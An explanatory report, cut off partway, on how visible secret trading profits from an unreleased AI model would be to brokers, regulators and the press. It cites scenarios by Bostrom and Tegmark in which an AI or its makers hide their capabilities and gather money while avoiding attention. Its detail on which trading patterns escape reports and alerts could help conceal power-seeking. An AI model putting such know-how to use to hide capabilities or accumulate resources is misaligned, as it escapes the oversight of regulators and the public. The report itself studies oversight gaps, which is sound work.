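# How visible sudden large trading profits are to regulators, counterparties and the press

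## What it means for trading profits to be noticed

An AI company usually has stronger models in-house than the ones it sells. Suppose that such a company, or a few of its staff acting on their own, uses an unreleased model to trade profitably in the financial markets. Even if they announce nothing, outsiders have some evidence of the profits from the first day, because a broker keeps their account, an exchange matches their orders, and some of the firms on the other side of the trades lose money. Someone who followed that evidence far enough might conclude that the company had a much more capable system than any it had shown.

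This matters because trading is one proposed way to turn a secret capability into money and power. It needs no customers and no product launch, and the proceeds can buy computing power, staff and influence. If outsiders reliably notice profits of this kind, markets provide a check on what an AI company can do in private. If they don't, the company could grow rich on a model that nobody outside had examined. (How much an AI could really earn by trading is a separate question from how visible a given profit would be.)

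### Earlier statements of the idea

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far outperform humans, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a scenario in which an AI hides its abilities while it prepares, and may raise money through lawful or unlawful business to pay for computing power and data. He doesn't single out trading there, though he does list subtle manipulation of financial markets among the ways a superintelligence might gain power. He also asks whether governments would notice a secret AI project in time. He thought this depended on intelligence agencies keeping track of the best-funded projects and the most capable researchers, and that they might miss a project entirely. He doesn't discuss unusual profits as a sign of such a project.

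*Life 3.0* (2017), by the physicist Max Tegmark, opens with a story about a secret group inside an AI company. Much of the story also appears in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*. The group's AI system, Prometheus, first does paid piecework online, but the group finds it cannot earn more than about $1 million a day this way without drawing attention. The group then considers the stock market, but new rules on derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) limit what it can do there, and its members expect to earn far more by selling their own products. *AGI achieved internally* (Thompson, 2023) reproduces a fuller text, in which they also consider hacking for inside information and betting on shares about to surge, but decide that this "wasn't worth the unwanted attention it might draw". They start a media company instead. Three months after launch, it takes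 in over $100 million a day, and outsiders begin to speculate about a strong AI. The story is not evidence about real markets, but it shows that Tegmark expected the sheer size of the income to start the speculation.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote in a March 2026 social media post that financial markets would be the easiest way to make money fast from a superhuman AI, "almost by definition". He wrote that the first lab to build one "would almost certainly keep it quiet for as long as they could", since trading would earn more than charging software developers for access. *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (gentic.news, 2026) quotes the post. Mollick doesn't say in the short post how long a lab could keep quiet, which would depend on how soon regulators, counterparties or the press noticed its profits.

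In *AI Can Steal Crypto Now*, Bloomberg finance columnist Matt Levine (2025) describes the generic AI business model as building a superintelligence, asking it how to make money, and then doing that.

Real cases so far are less dramatic. Around the end of 2015, Google's AI lab DeepMind began talks with the asset manager BlackRock about applying AI to trading. DeepMind later continued alone, with more than 20 researchers and engineers, and its AI at times beat the market in simulations, according to one person who knew the project. The work then fizzled out, and the public first heard of it in November 2025. However, what went unreported was a research project rather than a stream of profits. *As AI bubble warnings mount* (Goldman, 2025) profiles Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published a manifesto on the future of AI and built a hedge fund (a private investment fund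 for institutions and wealthy clients) of more than $1.5 billion on it. His views were public before the money came in, so the profits could not have exposed a secret.

Mollick's argument, the stock-market plan in Tegmark's story and DeepMind's project all concern trading *with* an AI, or letting it find the trades. People can also trade on *news* of an AI. Bostrom pointed out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that whoever first knows a market-moving technology has become feasible can profit by trading on that knowledge, even if the lead is brief. A lab that had built a cheap rival to its competitors' models could bet against their shares and then publish. Trading with an AI may produce thousands of small gains with no common theme, while trading on news of one tends to produce a single large gain close to a public event that is already drawing attention.

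### The parties to a trade

A broker sends a client's orders to the market and keeps the client's account. A prime broker is a bank that does much the same for hedge funds on a larger scale, lending to them, holding their assets and settling their trades. An exchange, such as the New York Stock Exchange, matches buyers with sellers and publishes the prices. Market makers are firms that continuously offer both to buy and to sell, so they take the other side of many trades. They earn the small gap between their buying and selling prices, and lose money to anyone who regularly knows more than they do.

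Three American bodies supervise most of this trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates shares and other securities, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates most derivatives. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the brokerage industry's own regulator and works under the SEC.

Besides buying shares outright, traders can use options, short sales and swaps. An option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price (a call) or sell it at a fixed price (a put) until a set date. Options cost much less than the shares, so a correct bet can multiply the stake. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back for less. A swap is a private contract with a bank in which the client receives the gain or pays the loss on an asset the client does not own.

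### Recorded, flagged, explained

"Noticed" can mean three things. A trade is *recorded* when data on it exist somewhere, *flagged* when someone singles it out as worth examining, and *explained* when someone establishes how it made money.

Suppose an engineer at an AI lab asks an unreleased model which companies are likely to report better sales than investors expect. The model uses only public data. The engineer follows its advice and buys $20,000 of call options on a clothing chain, then sells them for $60,000 after the chain reports a good quarter. The broker now has the account history. The exchange has the orders, as does the Consolidated Audit Trail, the US database of every order and trade in listed stocks and options. The tax authority will receive a statement of the gain.

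Most trades of this size go no further. This one might, because it came shortly before company news, a pattern that can trigger an automatic alert in the systems that search trading data. An analyst then checks whether the engineer has a relative at the clothing chain, once worked there, or knows one of its bankers. The analyst finds no such link and closes the file. Even after the first two stages, nobody outside the lab is any closer to the truth, which is in the lab's own usage logs, because the analyst was looking for a leak from the clothing chain and had no reason to ask about the engineer's employer.

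Even learning that a computer had picked the trade would explain little, because anyone who can pay for it can trade with AI. *ChatGPT Can't Pick the Stocks* (Levine, 2026) distinguishes two ways of doing so: training a model on past prices, which is roughly what a quantitative hedge fund does, and asking a general chatbot what to buy. To reach the third stage, someone would have to learn that the model was better than any on the market.

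How far a trade gets along this path depends on more than its size. Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events, caught a candidate for governor of California who had traded about $200 on the outcome of their own race, after its staff found an online video in which the candidate appeared to be making the trade. Kalshi froze the account, and the candidate admitted the breach and received a five-year ban and a penalty of ten times the initial stake. Although the sum was small, Kalshi had a complete explanation of the trade, largely from the trader. In another case, Kalshi's systems flagged someone who almost never lost on long-odds bets about a popular streamer's videos.

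People can also suspect a large trading profit without seeing any trading records. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable AI model, and a week later the chip-maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also runs a hedge fund. Levine's *OpenAI Doesn't Want AI* (2025) recounts that the investor Bill Ackman speculated in public that the fund had made a fortune on put options. Levine had no reason to think that it had, and thought such a bet out of character for a fund that trades on statistics. The crash and the two firms' shared ownership were enough to prompt Ackman's suspicion, but checking it would have taken account data that only brokers, exchanges and regulators hold.

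### Profit, return, position and turnover

"Huge trading gains" can refer to several quantities, and outsiders do not all see the same one. *Profit* is the money made. *Return* is profit divided by the capital that earned it. A *position* is what the trader holds, or has bet on, at a given moment. *Turnover* is the total value of everything bought and sold over a period. These quantities are connected by *leverage* and *edge*. Leverage is trading with borrowed money, which multiplies both gains and losses. Edge is the average net profit per dollar traded, which traders often express in basis points, or hundredths of a percent.

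Here are three invented traders who each make $10 million in a year, leaving out interest and fees.

| Trader | Own capital | Largest position | Turnover | Return | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys $5 million of options once and sells them for $15 million | $5 million | $15 million | $20 million | 200% | 5,000 basis points |
| Buys $100 million of shares and sells them again on each of 250 trading days | $100 million | $100 million | $50 billion | 10% | 2 basis points |
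| Borrows $800 million, buys $1 billion of shares and sells after a 1% rise | $200 million | $1.01 billion | $2.01 billion | 5% | About 50 basis points |

The option buyer's broker would see an account triple on a single bet, and anyone reviewing trades ahead of news would want to know about the timing. The daily trader's return would attract little interest, but its volume of $200 million a day is far above the level at which a trader must register with the SEC as a "large trader". The market makers who deal with it may also find that they lose slightly more often than they should. The third trader has the lowest return, yet its prime broker would follow it closely, because a 20% fall in the shares would wipe out the trader's own money and the broker would bear any further losses.

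None of these outsiders necessarily knows the $10 million figure. A broker knows about the accounts a client holds with it, but not those held elsewhere. A market maker knows what it lost, but on an exchange it often doesn't know to whom. So asking what profit makes a trader visible isn't very informative unless one also states how much capital and how many trades the profit took.

### Profit alone is no offence

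Under US law, a large trading profit does not break any rule by itself. Regulators look for particular kinds of conduct, including insider trading, manipulation, and fraud on clients or investors. Insider trading means trading on material information that is not public and that the trader may not lawfully use. Manipulation covers trades or statements meant to create a false price. Regulators also worry about traders who borrow so much that their losses could bring down their lenders. *Artificial Insider* (2026), a law-review article on AI and the insider trading ban, notes that some dissenters would let insiders trade. They usually argue that such trading makes prices more accurate. The usual reply is that everyone else will trade less if they expect to lose to insiders.

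A company that uses a superior model to analyse public information seems to fall outside all of these. Legally, it resembles a fund with unusually good analysts. Trading on news of the model is closer to being illegal. Levine thought the trade in the DeepSeek hypothetical would probably not be insider trading under US law, since neither the AI company nor its hedge fund owed anyone a duty not to trade on its own information about its own product. Ackman also thought it legal, unless DeepSeek had lied about its costs. Levine agreed that lying about the model would look like manipulation or fraud, and added that the legal position might be less clear in other countries and that people would be angry in any case. These are the opinions of a columnist and an investor, not rulings, but the reasoning is consistent with US insider-trading law, which depends on the breach of a duty.

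For the same reason, a few insiders may be in a worse legal position than their company would be. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a person commits fraud by trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. An employee who secretly bets on their employer's unannounced model could fit that description, even if the employer could lawfully have placed the same bet. Israeli authorities applied a similar idea to state secrets when they arrested several people, including army reservists, for allegedly using classified information to place bets.

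The law therefore shapes what investigators look for. When they see a startling profit, they check whether someone leaked information, lied, rigged a price or endangered a lender. If they find none of these, they have little legal reason to ask how the trader became so good at forecasting.

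## Judging whether a profit is out of the ordinary

Before people ask how a trader became so good at forecasting, they have to decide that the trader is unusually good, which depends on whom they compare the trader with. A billion dollars in a year is modest for the biggest trading firms but astonishing for five engineers with a brokerage account. Even a profit far larger than everyone else's may come more from luck or borrowed money than from skill.

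### What large traders ordinarily earn

The largest trading firms outside the banks are mostly market makers that also invest their own money. Hedgeweek reported the 2025 trading revenue of three of them. The 2026 figures come from *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026), Eastmoney's *城堡证券前九个月净交易收入达创纪录的150亿美元* (2026) for Citadel Securities, and Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility*.

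| Firm | Trading revenue in 2025 | Trading revenue in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | $39.6 billion | More than $40 billion by mid-August |
| Citadel Securities | $12.2 billion | $15 billion in the first nine months |
| Hudson River Trading | $12.3 billion | $11.4 billion in the second quarter alone |

Jane Street's totals include gains on long-term investments, and they passed $40 billion this year despite a loss of about $15 billion in July. Revenue also overstates profit. Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026) reports that the firm earned about $6.5 billion in 2025 before interest, tax and depreciation. Still, these firms are so large that an extra $1 billion would hardly be noticeable. Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026) reports that all non-bank trading firms together took in $114 billion in 2025, up 45% in a year, so $1 billion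 is less than 1% of their combined revenue.

At a smaller firm, the same sum would be hard to miss. Virtu, a publicly traded market maker, had net income of $284.9 million in the second quarter of 2026 (Chmiel, 2026, *Virtu Revenue Hits $1.19 Billion, but Q2 Profit Slips*). At that rate, an extra billion dollars would nearly double its annual profit.

Hedge funds earn more in total: the investment firm LCH estimates that they made $543.0 billion for their investors in 2025 (Hedge Fund Alpha, *Top 20 Hedge Funds Earn $115B In 2025*). The London fund manager TCI made $18.9 billion of that, which Institutional Investor called the biggest annual gain ever. The previous records were Citadel's $16 billion in 2022 and the $15 billion that John Paulson made in 2007 by betting against subprime mortgages (Fortune, 2023). LCH updates its ranking each January, so comparable totals for 2026 are not yet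 available.

TCI's record did not require an extraordinary return. Its fund rose 27.8%, and it manages more than $77 billion. In the same year, Bridgewater's Pure Alpha II fund returned 34%, while the main funds at Citadel and Millennium gained a little over 10%, according to Fortune (2026). A new fund that made $1 billion on $5 billion of capital would have a 20% return, well within this range.

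An unknown engineer who made a billion dollars would stand out even among the best-paid hedge fund managers. A manager had to make at least $470 million to be one of the 25 on Institutional Investor's list in 2025, and most of the people on it had appeared there before. The number of people who share a profit also matters. Jane Street had 3,500 employees in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026), which works out at about $11 million of revenue each, whereas five people who made a billion dollars between them would have earned $200 million each.

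### How long skill takes to show

An outsider who can see a trader's returns over time, not just the total profit, can test whether luck would explain them. The usual starting point is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average yearly return above what cash would have earned, divided by the yearly volatility of the returns. Volatility is the standard deviation of the returns, or roughly how far they typically differ from their average.

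Good and bad spells partly cancel out over time, so the average becomes more reliable as the record gets longer. After *T* years, the uncertainty in the average yearly return is the volatility divided by √*T*. Dividing the average return above cash by that uncertainty gives the t-statistic:

t = Sharpe ratio × √years

A trader without skill will usually have a t-statistic near zero. If returns follow a bell curve, such a trader has about a 1 in 740 chance of exceeding 3 by luck. A t-statistic of 3 therefore looks convincing for a fund picked in advance, but people are likely to talk about a fund because it has already done well. Among 10,000 funds with no skill, about 13 will reach 3 by luck. A t-statistic of 5 is a much safer threshold, because there is only about a 1 in 350 chance that any of the 10,000 would reach it.

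| Sharpe ratio | Time to reach t = 5 | Share of months below the return on cash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 years | 44% |
| 1 | 25 years | 39% |
| 3 | 2.8 years | 19% |
| 10 | 3 months | 0.2% |

An investor with a respectable Sharpe ratio of 1 could work for a whole career without producing much statistical evidence that their profits were out of the ordinary. An AI trading at a ratio of 10 would produce clear evidence within a quarter, but only for someone who could see its daily or weekly results. A broker can see those results for the accounts it keeps, but a journalist who hears only that a firm made $300 million lacks the data for a statistical test.

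A high t-statistic makes luck unlikely, but it cannot show whether the profit came from superhuman forecasting, hidden risk or, as in the Madoff case below, fraud. Someone who sells insurance against market crashes, for example, collects a steady income and has a high t-statistic until there is a crash. A fund that simply held AI shares while they rose would also have a high t-statistic, so its returns should be compared with those of similar shares and not only with cash.

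### How fast money can grow

Leverage makes a return harder to interpret. In 1956 John Kelly, a scientist at Bell Labs, worked out how much a gambler or investor with an edge should bet to make their money grow fastest in the long run. Suppose a portfolio earns an average of *m* a year above cash, with volatility *s*, and the trader uses borrowed money to hold *L* times their own capital. The long-run growth rate above cash is then approximately:

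growth = *L* × *m* − *L*² × *s*² ÷ 2

The first term is the extra profit from holding more. The second is the growth lost to swings in value, since a portfolio that loses half must then double to recover. This loss rises with the square of leverage, so at high enough leverage it exceeds the profit. The best leverage is *m* ÷ *s*², the average return above cash divided by the variance. At that level the growth rate is half the square of the Sharpe ratio. A trader who uses twice the best leverage can expect no long-run growth above cash, and one who uses much more than that will eventually lose nearly everything.

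Aaron Brown, a former head of financial market research at the investment firm AQR, applied this rule to Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI-focused hedge fund, which had reported a 439% return for the first half of 2026. In *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning* (2026), Brown supposes a portfolio with a 40% average return above cash and 50% volatility, which he considers very optimistic. Its Sharpe ratio is 0.8, its best leverage is 0.40 ÷ 0.50², or 1.6, and its best growth rate is 0.8² ÷ 2, or 0.32 a year. Half a year of continuous compounding at that rate would multiply the fund's value by *e*^0.16, a gain of about 17%.

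That is only the typical result. Brown estimates that such a fund would double in six months about once every three years and triple about once every ten, but that a 439% gain would occur less than once a century. These frequencies are consistent with the formula if the fund's compounded growth follows a bell curve.

Reversing the calculation gives the Sharpe ratio a trader would need to typically gain 439% in half a year. The fund's value has to multiply by 5.39, which takes a continuous growth rate of about 3.4 a year. With full Kelly leverage, that growth rate requires a Sharpe ratio of about 2.6. If the portfolio has 50% volatility before leverage, it must earn about 130% a year above cash, and the trader must hold positions worth more than five times their own capital. Even if a trader that good existed, their t-statistic after six months would be only about 1.8.

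A trader can reach such a return more easily by borrowing recklessly. If the trader in Brown's example used leverage of 3.2 instead of 1.6, the typical gain would fall to zero, but the chance of making 439% or more in a given half-year would rise from about 1 in 280 to about 1 in 15. A trader with no edge and an equally volatile portfolio would have about a 1 in 50 chance at leverage of 3.2, which is several times the skilled trader's chance at the more sensible 1.6. Brown similarly argues that lucky people who bet too much are far more common than lucky people with real insight. The Free Press reported that Aschenbrenner had borrowed an enormous amount to buy shares.

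Brown starts from what a very good human investor might achieve, so his argument shows that 439% is implausible for such a person but does not rule it out for a secret AI. An AI with a Sharpe ratio of 5 could produce that return with much less than the Kelly leverage. But an outsider who sees only the one return cannot distinguish this case from other, more common explanations. A huge gain over a few months is therefore good evidence that someone took a large risk, but only weak evidence that they could forecast.

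### Smooth returns and the Madoff case

A skilled trader who borrows little may have an unremarkable yearly return but hardly ever has a losing month. Luck can easily produce one enormous gain, but years of steady gains would require good luck month after month. Such records can be faked, and genuine ones are rare. The best known is that of Medallion, the in-house fund of the quantitative firm Renaissance Technologies.

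Bernard Madoff, a prominent New York market maker, also managed money for clients and reported steady gains to them for many years. He was running a Ponzi scheme, paying old clients with money from new ones. Harry Markopolos, who managed options portfolios at a competing firm, looked into Madoff's returns around the start of 2000 because colleagues wanted to sell a similar product.

Madoff claimed to hold 30 to 35 large American shares that together tracked the S&P 100 index, and to use options on that index to protect against losses in exchange for some of the gains. In *Testimony of Harry Markopolos*, Markopolos (2009) describes using a one-page marketing document to compare Madoff's results with the broader S&P 500 index. Madoff reported losses in only 3 of 87 months, while the index fell in 28. He claimed 82% of the index's return with less than 22% of its risk. His returns had only a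 6% correlation with the index, while Markopolos considered 30% to 60% acceptable for a strategy that held those shares. Markopolos also looked up how many S&P 100 options existed and found too few for Madoff's claimed strategy.

Markopolos suspected fraud within five minutes and thought he had proved it in under four hours. The t-statistic also rules out luck. If returns follow a bell curve, a fund that loses money in 3 of 87 months has an average monthly gain about 1.8 times its monthly volatility. That corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of about 6 and, over 87 months, a t-statistic of about 17. Both figures are somewhat too high because they measure gains from zero instead of from the return on cash.

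Markopolos considered two explanations for Madoff's returns, both criminal. Either the returns were fictional and Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, or they were real and he was front-running, which means trading just ahead of orders that customers had sent to his brokerage. Markopolos calculated that front-running could have earned 30% to 60% a year, so he took it seriously at first. He began to favour the Ponzi explanation in 2002, when he learned that Madoff was still taking new money. A front-runner would not want new money, because more capital would lower the returns and raise the odds of getting caught.

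An AI with a real edge would pass some of these tests. Its trades would exist, so comparing them with the size of the options market would not expose it, and its returns would not have to match a strategy described in a brochure. But anyone who saw a record as smooth as Madoff's would probably first suspect fraud or front-running, as Markopolos did. Few people would see the record, because a company trading its own money has no need to publish its returns. Markopolos had Madoff's monthly returns because the funds that fed money to him used them to attract clients.

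Markopolos first took his analysis to the SEC in May 2000. He sent expanded versions in 2001 and 2005, and further material in 2007 and 2008. In oral testimony printed in the House Committee on Financial Services' *Assessing the Madoff Ponzi Scheme and Regulatory Failures* (2009), he put the fraud at $3 billion to $7 billion when he first warned the SEC, $12 billion to $20 billion in October 2001 and $30 billion in November 2005. The SEC's Inspector General, David Kotz, dates the 2001 and 2005 submissions to March and October of those years, respectively. The 2005 version was titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud" and listed about 30 warning signs.

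*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009) explains why the SEC failed to act on warnings about Madoff. Between 1992 and 2008, the SEC received six substantive complaints about him, counting all of Markopolos's as one, and knew of two articles that questioned his returns. It carried out two investigations and three examinations, but staff never checked with an independent third party that Madoff's trades had taken place. Kotz's expert advisers considered that check the most critical step.

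SEC staff came close to uncovering Madoff's fraud several times. In one examination, they drafted a letter asking the brokerage industry's self-regulator for trading data, but never sent it because they decided the data would take too long to review. In another, a financial institution that Madoff said cleared his trades replied that his account showed no activity for the period in question, and nobody followed this up. The investigators who handled the 2005 complaint learned that Madoff had held no options on a date they had asked about, but they didn't pursue it.

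Kotz blamed inexperienced staff and poor planning, and found no evidence that personal ties to Madoff's family had influenced the work. The 2004 and 2005 examinations concentrated on front-running, so examiners paid little attention to signs that there was no trading at all. Two offices were running the examinations at the same time, and neither knew about the other until Madoff told one of the teams. Both teams were surprised to find that his little-known investment business was making much more money than his famous market-making firm, but none of the examiners treated this as a cause for concern.

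Several private firms that considered investing with Madoff looked at the same warning signs and decided against it, though they had no power to demand documents. Others were reassured because the SEC had examined him and found nothing. The scheme lasted until December 2008, when clients caught up in the financial crisis asked for more cash than Madoff had, and he confessed.

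## What brokers and lenders learn about a profitable client

Even a company that trades only its own money and publishes no returns has to tell its broker who it is before the first trade, and the broker can see its gains and losses every day after that.

### Opening an account

Brokers collect most of what they know about a client when the account is opened, through know-your-customer checks. For an individual in the US, the broker takes a name, address, date of birth and identification number, usually a Social Security number, and checks them against documents or databases. FINRA's rules also require brokers to make reasonable efforts to learn the client's occupation and employer, so if an engineer at an AI lab opened an account, the broker would probably have the lab's name on file from the first day. Clients who want to trade options also state their income, net worth and experience,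 which the broker uses to decide what kinds of options trades to allow.

If the client is a company, the broker must also identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. A 2016 rule of the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) defines them as everyone who owns at least 25% of the company, plus one person who runs it. The broker collects much the same details about each of them as about an individual client, as the law firm Troutman (2026) explains. The rule covers stockbrokers, futures brokers and banks, according to Mondaq, a legal news site.

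An AI company with many investors might have no owner above 25%, and the broker's file would then name only an executive. Companies listed on the main US exchanges and their majority-owned subsidiaries are exempt from this identification requirement.

In February 2026 FinCEN stopped requiring brokers to repeat the ownership check whenever a company opened another account. According to Orrick's *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026), brokers now have to check only when a company opens its first account, when facts cast doubt on what it said earlier, and when their own risk procedures call for it. An established corporate client can now open a separate account for a new trading strategy without naming its owners again, although a new subsidiary would count as a new client.

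The broker must also understand what the account is for, so that it can judge what activity is normal. A technology company might say it wants to invest spare cash in government bonds and expects to trade a few times a month. US law doesn't generally require brokers to find out where a client's money came from. They ask when a client seems risky, and must ask in a few cases, such as private banking accounts for wealthy foreigners.

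The British and EU rules are similar, but the ownership threshold is currently *more than* 25%, and firms are expected to look into the source of a client's money where necessary. EU rules also require a broker to consider the types of strategy a client will use, its past trading pattern and the volume it expects to trade before giving it direct electronic access to an exchange. A company that planned to let an AI send thousands of orders a day would have to describe that plan in outline but would not have to hand over the model.

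### Comparing the trades with the profile

After the account opens, the broker compares what the client does with what it expected. Anti-money-laundering systems pay most attention to deposits, withdrawals and transfers, because their main purpose is to find criminal money. (Brokers also run separate checks for insider trading and manipulation.)

Suppose the engineer deposits $20,000 and turns it into $2 million in a year by trading options. The balance no longer fits the profile of a salaried employee with modest savings, and a large withdrawal might prompt someone to review the account. The reviewer would immediately see where the money came from, because the broker has a record of every trade. If the engineer moved the $2 million to a bank, the bank might also ask where it came from, and a brokerage statement would normally be a good answer.

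A trading profit comes with documents that prove its origin, so the trader doesn't have to invent a lawful one, as a money launderer does. The documents don't show why the trades succeeded, but someone checking for dirty money has little need to know that.

A broker is more likely to ask questions about a company's account if its *activity* changes. If the technology company that expected to buy a few bonds a month starts trading $200 million of shares a day, its broker will want to know why, whether or not the trades make money. The company could truthfully reply that it has started a quantitative trading business. The broker would update the profile, perhaps ask who runs the business and what controls it has, and then treat the new volume as normal.

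### Suspicious activity reports

When a broker can't explain what it sees, it may have to file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN. The duty applies to a transaction, or a group of related transactions, that involves at least $5,000. The broker must file if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any of the following:

- The money comes from crime, or the client is trying to disguise its origin.
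- The client is trying to get around the anti-money-laundering rules.
- The client is using the broker to commit a crime.
- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is unlike what this client would normally do, and the broker knows of no reasonable explanation after looking into it.

Profit alone does not trigger a report. The $5,000 threshold applies to the money or assets involved, not the gain, so nearly every serious trader exceeds it, and whether the broker files a report depends on suspicion. An astonishing run of gains could fall under the last ground, but only if the broker doesn't consider skill or luck a reasonable explanation.

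The timing of a trade is more likely to arouse suspicion than its profit. FINRA's 2019 list of warning signs includes a large purchase of shares or options shortly before news that moves the price. An AI that was very good at predicting company results might produce that pattern repeatedly, and a broker could reasonably report it as possible insider trading even if the AI had used only public data. Thousands of small gains spread across hundreds of companies' shares would give the broker much less to report.

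Brokers usually have 30 days to file a suspicious activity report after they detect the facts that call for one, and they are not allowed to tell the client. A profit can therefore be flagged without the trader or the public knowing, though the report may not lead to an investigation. FinCEN received about 4.7 million reports from all types of institution in the year to September 2024, mostly from banks and money-transfer businesses. Teams around the country review some of them, but investigators often search the database for names that have already come up in a case. Britain and the EU set no minimum amount for such reports.

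Fund managers in the US do not yet have the same duties. In 2024 FinCEN adopted a rule that would treat many investment advisers, including hedge fund managers, as financial institutions and require them to run anti-money-laundering programmes and file suspicious activity reports, as Katten's *FinCEN Finalizes 2028 Compliance Date for Adviser AML Programs* explains. The rule was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but FinCEN (2025) postponed it to 1 January 2028 and plans to revisit its scope. Fund managers in Britain and the EU already have duties of this kind.

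The delay matters if insiders put their money into a fund, because the manager has no federal duty to report suspicions about them until 2028. It makes little difference for a company that trades its own money, because the rule would not normally apply to a company with no clients to advise, and its broker already has to report suspicious activity.

### What a prime broker sees

A prime broker watches its clients more closely than an ordinary broker does, because it lends them its own money. According to O'Reilly's *The Quick and the Dead*, the prime broker sets the *margin* (the share of a purchase that the fund must pay for itself), lends the rest, and holds the securities as collateral. If the securities fall in value, the broker makes a *margin call*, a demand for more cash that the fund must meet to keep the position.

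Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own, and its prime broker requires it to have capital worth at least 25% of its holdings. The fund borrows $300 million and buys $400 million of shares. The table shows, in millions of dollars, what happens if the shares then move by 10%.

| | Holdings | Loan | Fund's capital | Most it may hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 400 | 300 | 100 | 400 |
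| After a 10% rise | 440 | 300 | 140 | 560 |
| After a 10% fall | 360 | 300 | 60 | 240 |

After the fall, the fund must find another $30 million or sell $120 million of shares, whereas after the rise it can borrow another $120 million to buy more. A gain makes the client look safer under the lender's formula, so the lender will usually offer it more credit.

The prime broker values the client's positions at least once a day, so it knows the client's daily gains, borrowing and leverage at that bank. It can also see how the client trades, and could calculate the client's Sharpe ratio from its own records.

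The bank's credit staff question a fund before accepting it as a client and again at regular reviews. They ask about its strategy, its usual and maximum leverage, how quickly it could sell its positions, who manages its risk and when its investors can withdraw. The fund can answer in general terms, for example that it uses machine learning to trade shares in large American companies, as many quantitative funds do. The bank would not expect to see the model. If the fund belonged to an AI company, the staff might well guess that the company's own model chose the trades, but they could not tell from the answers whether it was a model that anyone could buy.

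The bank asks these questions mainly to find out how it could lose money. Its agreement with a fund often lets it end the relationship if the fund's assets fall by more than a set percentage in a month, a quarter or a year, but normally has no matching clause for gains. A client's gain usually costs the bank nothing. When a bank sells a client a swap on a share, it typically buys the share itself, so if the price rises, its gain on the share roughly covers what it owes the client. It also earns fees and interest.

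Large funds usually have several prime brokers, partly because many clients of Lehman Brothers struggled to recover their assets after it failed in 2008. Each bank therefore sees only part of a fund's positions. If a fund holds $1 billion of the same company's shares at each of five banks, none of them sees a $5 billion position unless the fund reports it. The banks may not know the fund's profit either, since a gain at one could offset a loss at another. Many funds send their lenders a monthly figure for total assets, but the banks have to trust it.

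### Archegos

Archegos Capital Management shows how large a profit can become while only lenders see it. It was the family office of the investor Bill Hwang, so it managed his own fortune and took no outside money. Like an AI company trading for itself, it had no investors to whom it had to report its returns.

Know-your-customer checks could have turned up Hwang's history, because his earlier hedge fund pleaded guilty in 2012 to fraud in an insider trading case. Goldman Sachs at one time refused to take him as a client but later changed its mind, for reasons that were unclear, according to Fortune (2021). Goldman may have decided that enough time had passed since the illegal trades, and Archegos had by then become bigger than many hedge funds.

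US prosecutors later put Archegos's capital at about $1.5 billion in March 2020 and more than $36 billion a year later. Over the same period, its positions grew from about $10 billion to $160 billion. It held most of them through swaps with several banks, so its name did not appear in public lists of shareholders. Despite this growth, few people outside Wall Street had heard of it.

In late March 2021 several of Archegos's largest holdings fell sharply, led by the media company ViacomCBS. On 25 March, Archegos told its lenders that it had $120 billion of positions and only $9 billion to $10 billion of capital left. Some banks began to declare it in default the next morning. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion, and the banks together lost more than $10 billion.

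The law firm Paul, Weiss's report for Credit Suisse's board, published in July 2021, found no fraud by the bank's staff but a fundamental failure of management and controls. The staff had a great deal of information about Archegos. In 2019 the bank had cut the margin on Archegos's swaps from an average of about 20% to 7.5%, which would let a client hold positions worth about 13 times its own capital. Archegos repeatedly broke the bank's risk limits, and employees discussed the breaches but didn't force it to reduce its positions. In early 2021 the bank proposed a higher margin that would vary with the portfolio's risk, and Archegos kept putting off the discussion.

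While that proposal went unanswered, Credit Suisse paid Archegos $2.4 billion between 11 and 19 March because Archegos's positions had gained value. The payments gave the bank's staff very strong evidence of their client's profits. They worried about how Archegos would cover a loss, but they could see that its gains came from borrowing heavily to hold shares that were rising.

A jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation in July 2024, after prosecutors argued that Archegos had driven up the shares with its own buying and lied to banks about its portfolio. A lender that could see all of Archegos's positions might have suspected the manipulation, but each bank knew only the positions it had with Archegos and what the firm told it about the rest.

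Banks became stricter after Archegos. *After Archegos, prime brokers put the squeeze on hedge funds*, in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that Bank of America and Morgan Stanley told a British fund to expect higher margins on swaps tied to single companies. A US hedge fund manager was surprised to hear from bank risk managers who had never called before.

### Situational Awareness

Five years later, another heavily indebted investor, Leopold Aschenbrenner, grew very rich and nearly collapsed financially, this time in public. He had launched his AI hedge fund, Situational Awareness, in 2024 with backing from investors including the founders of the payments company Stripe. He had no previous investment experience, according to *Feds Investigating Wall Street Bro After His AI Hedge Fund Imploded Spectacularly* (Landymore, 2026).

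The fund managed more than $20 billion before its crisis in the summer of 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. *The SEC wants to know who lent Aschenbrenner the money* (Dina, 2026) cites much higher figures for the peak. The New York Times reported more than $30 billion, plus tens of billions in borrowing, while the Wall Street Journal and CNBC reported $45 billion. The fund disclosed eight employees in a regulatory filing in June 2026.

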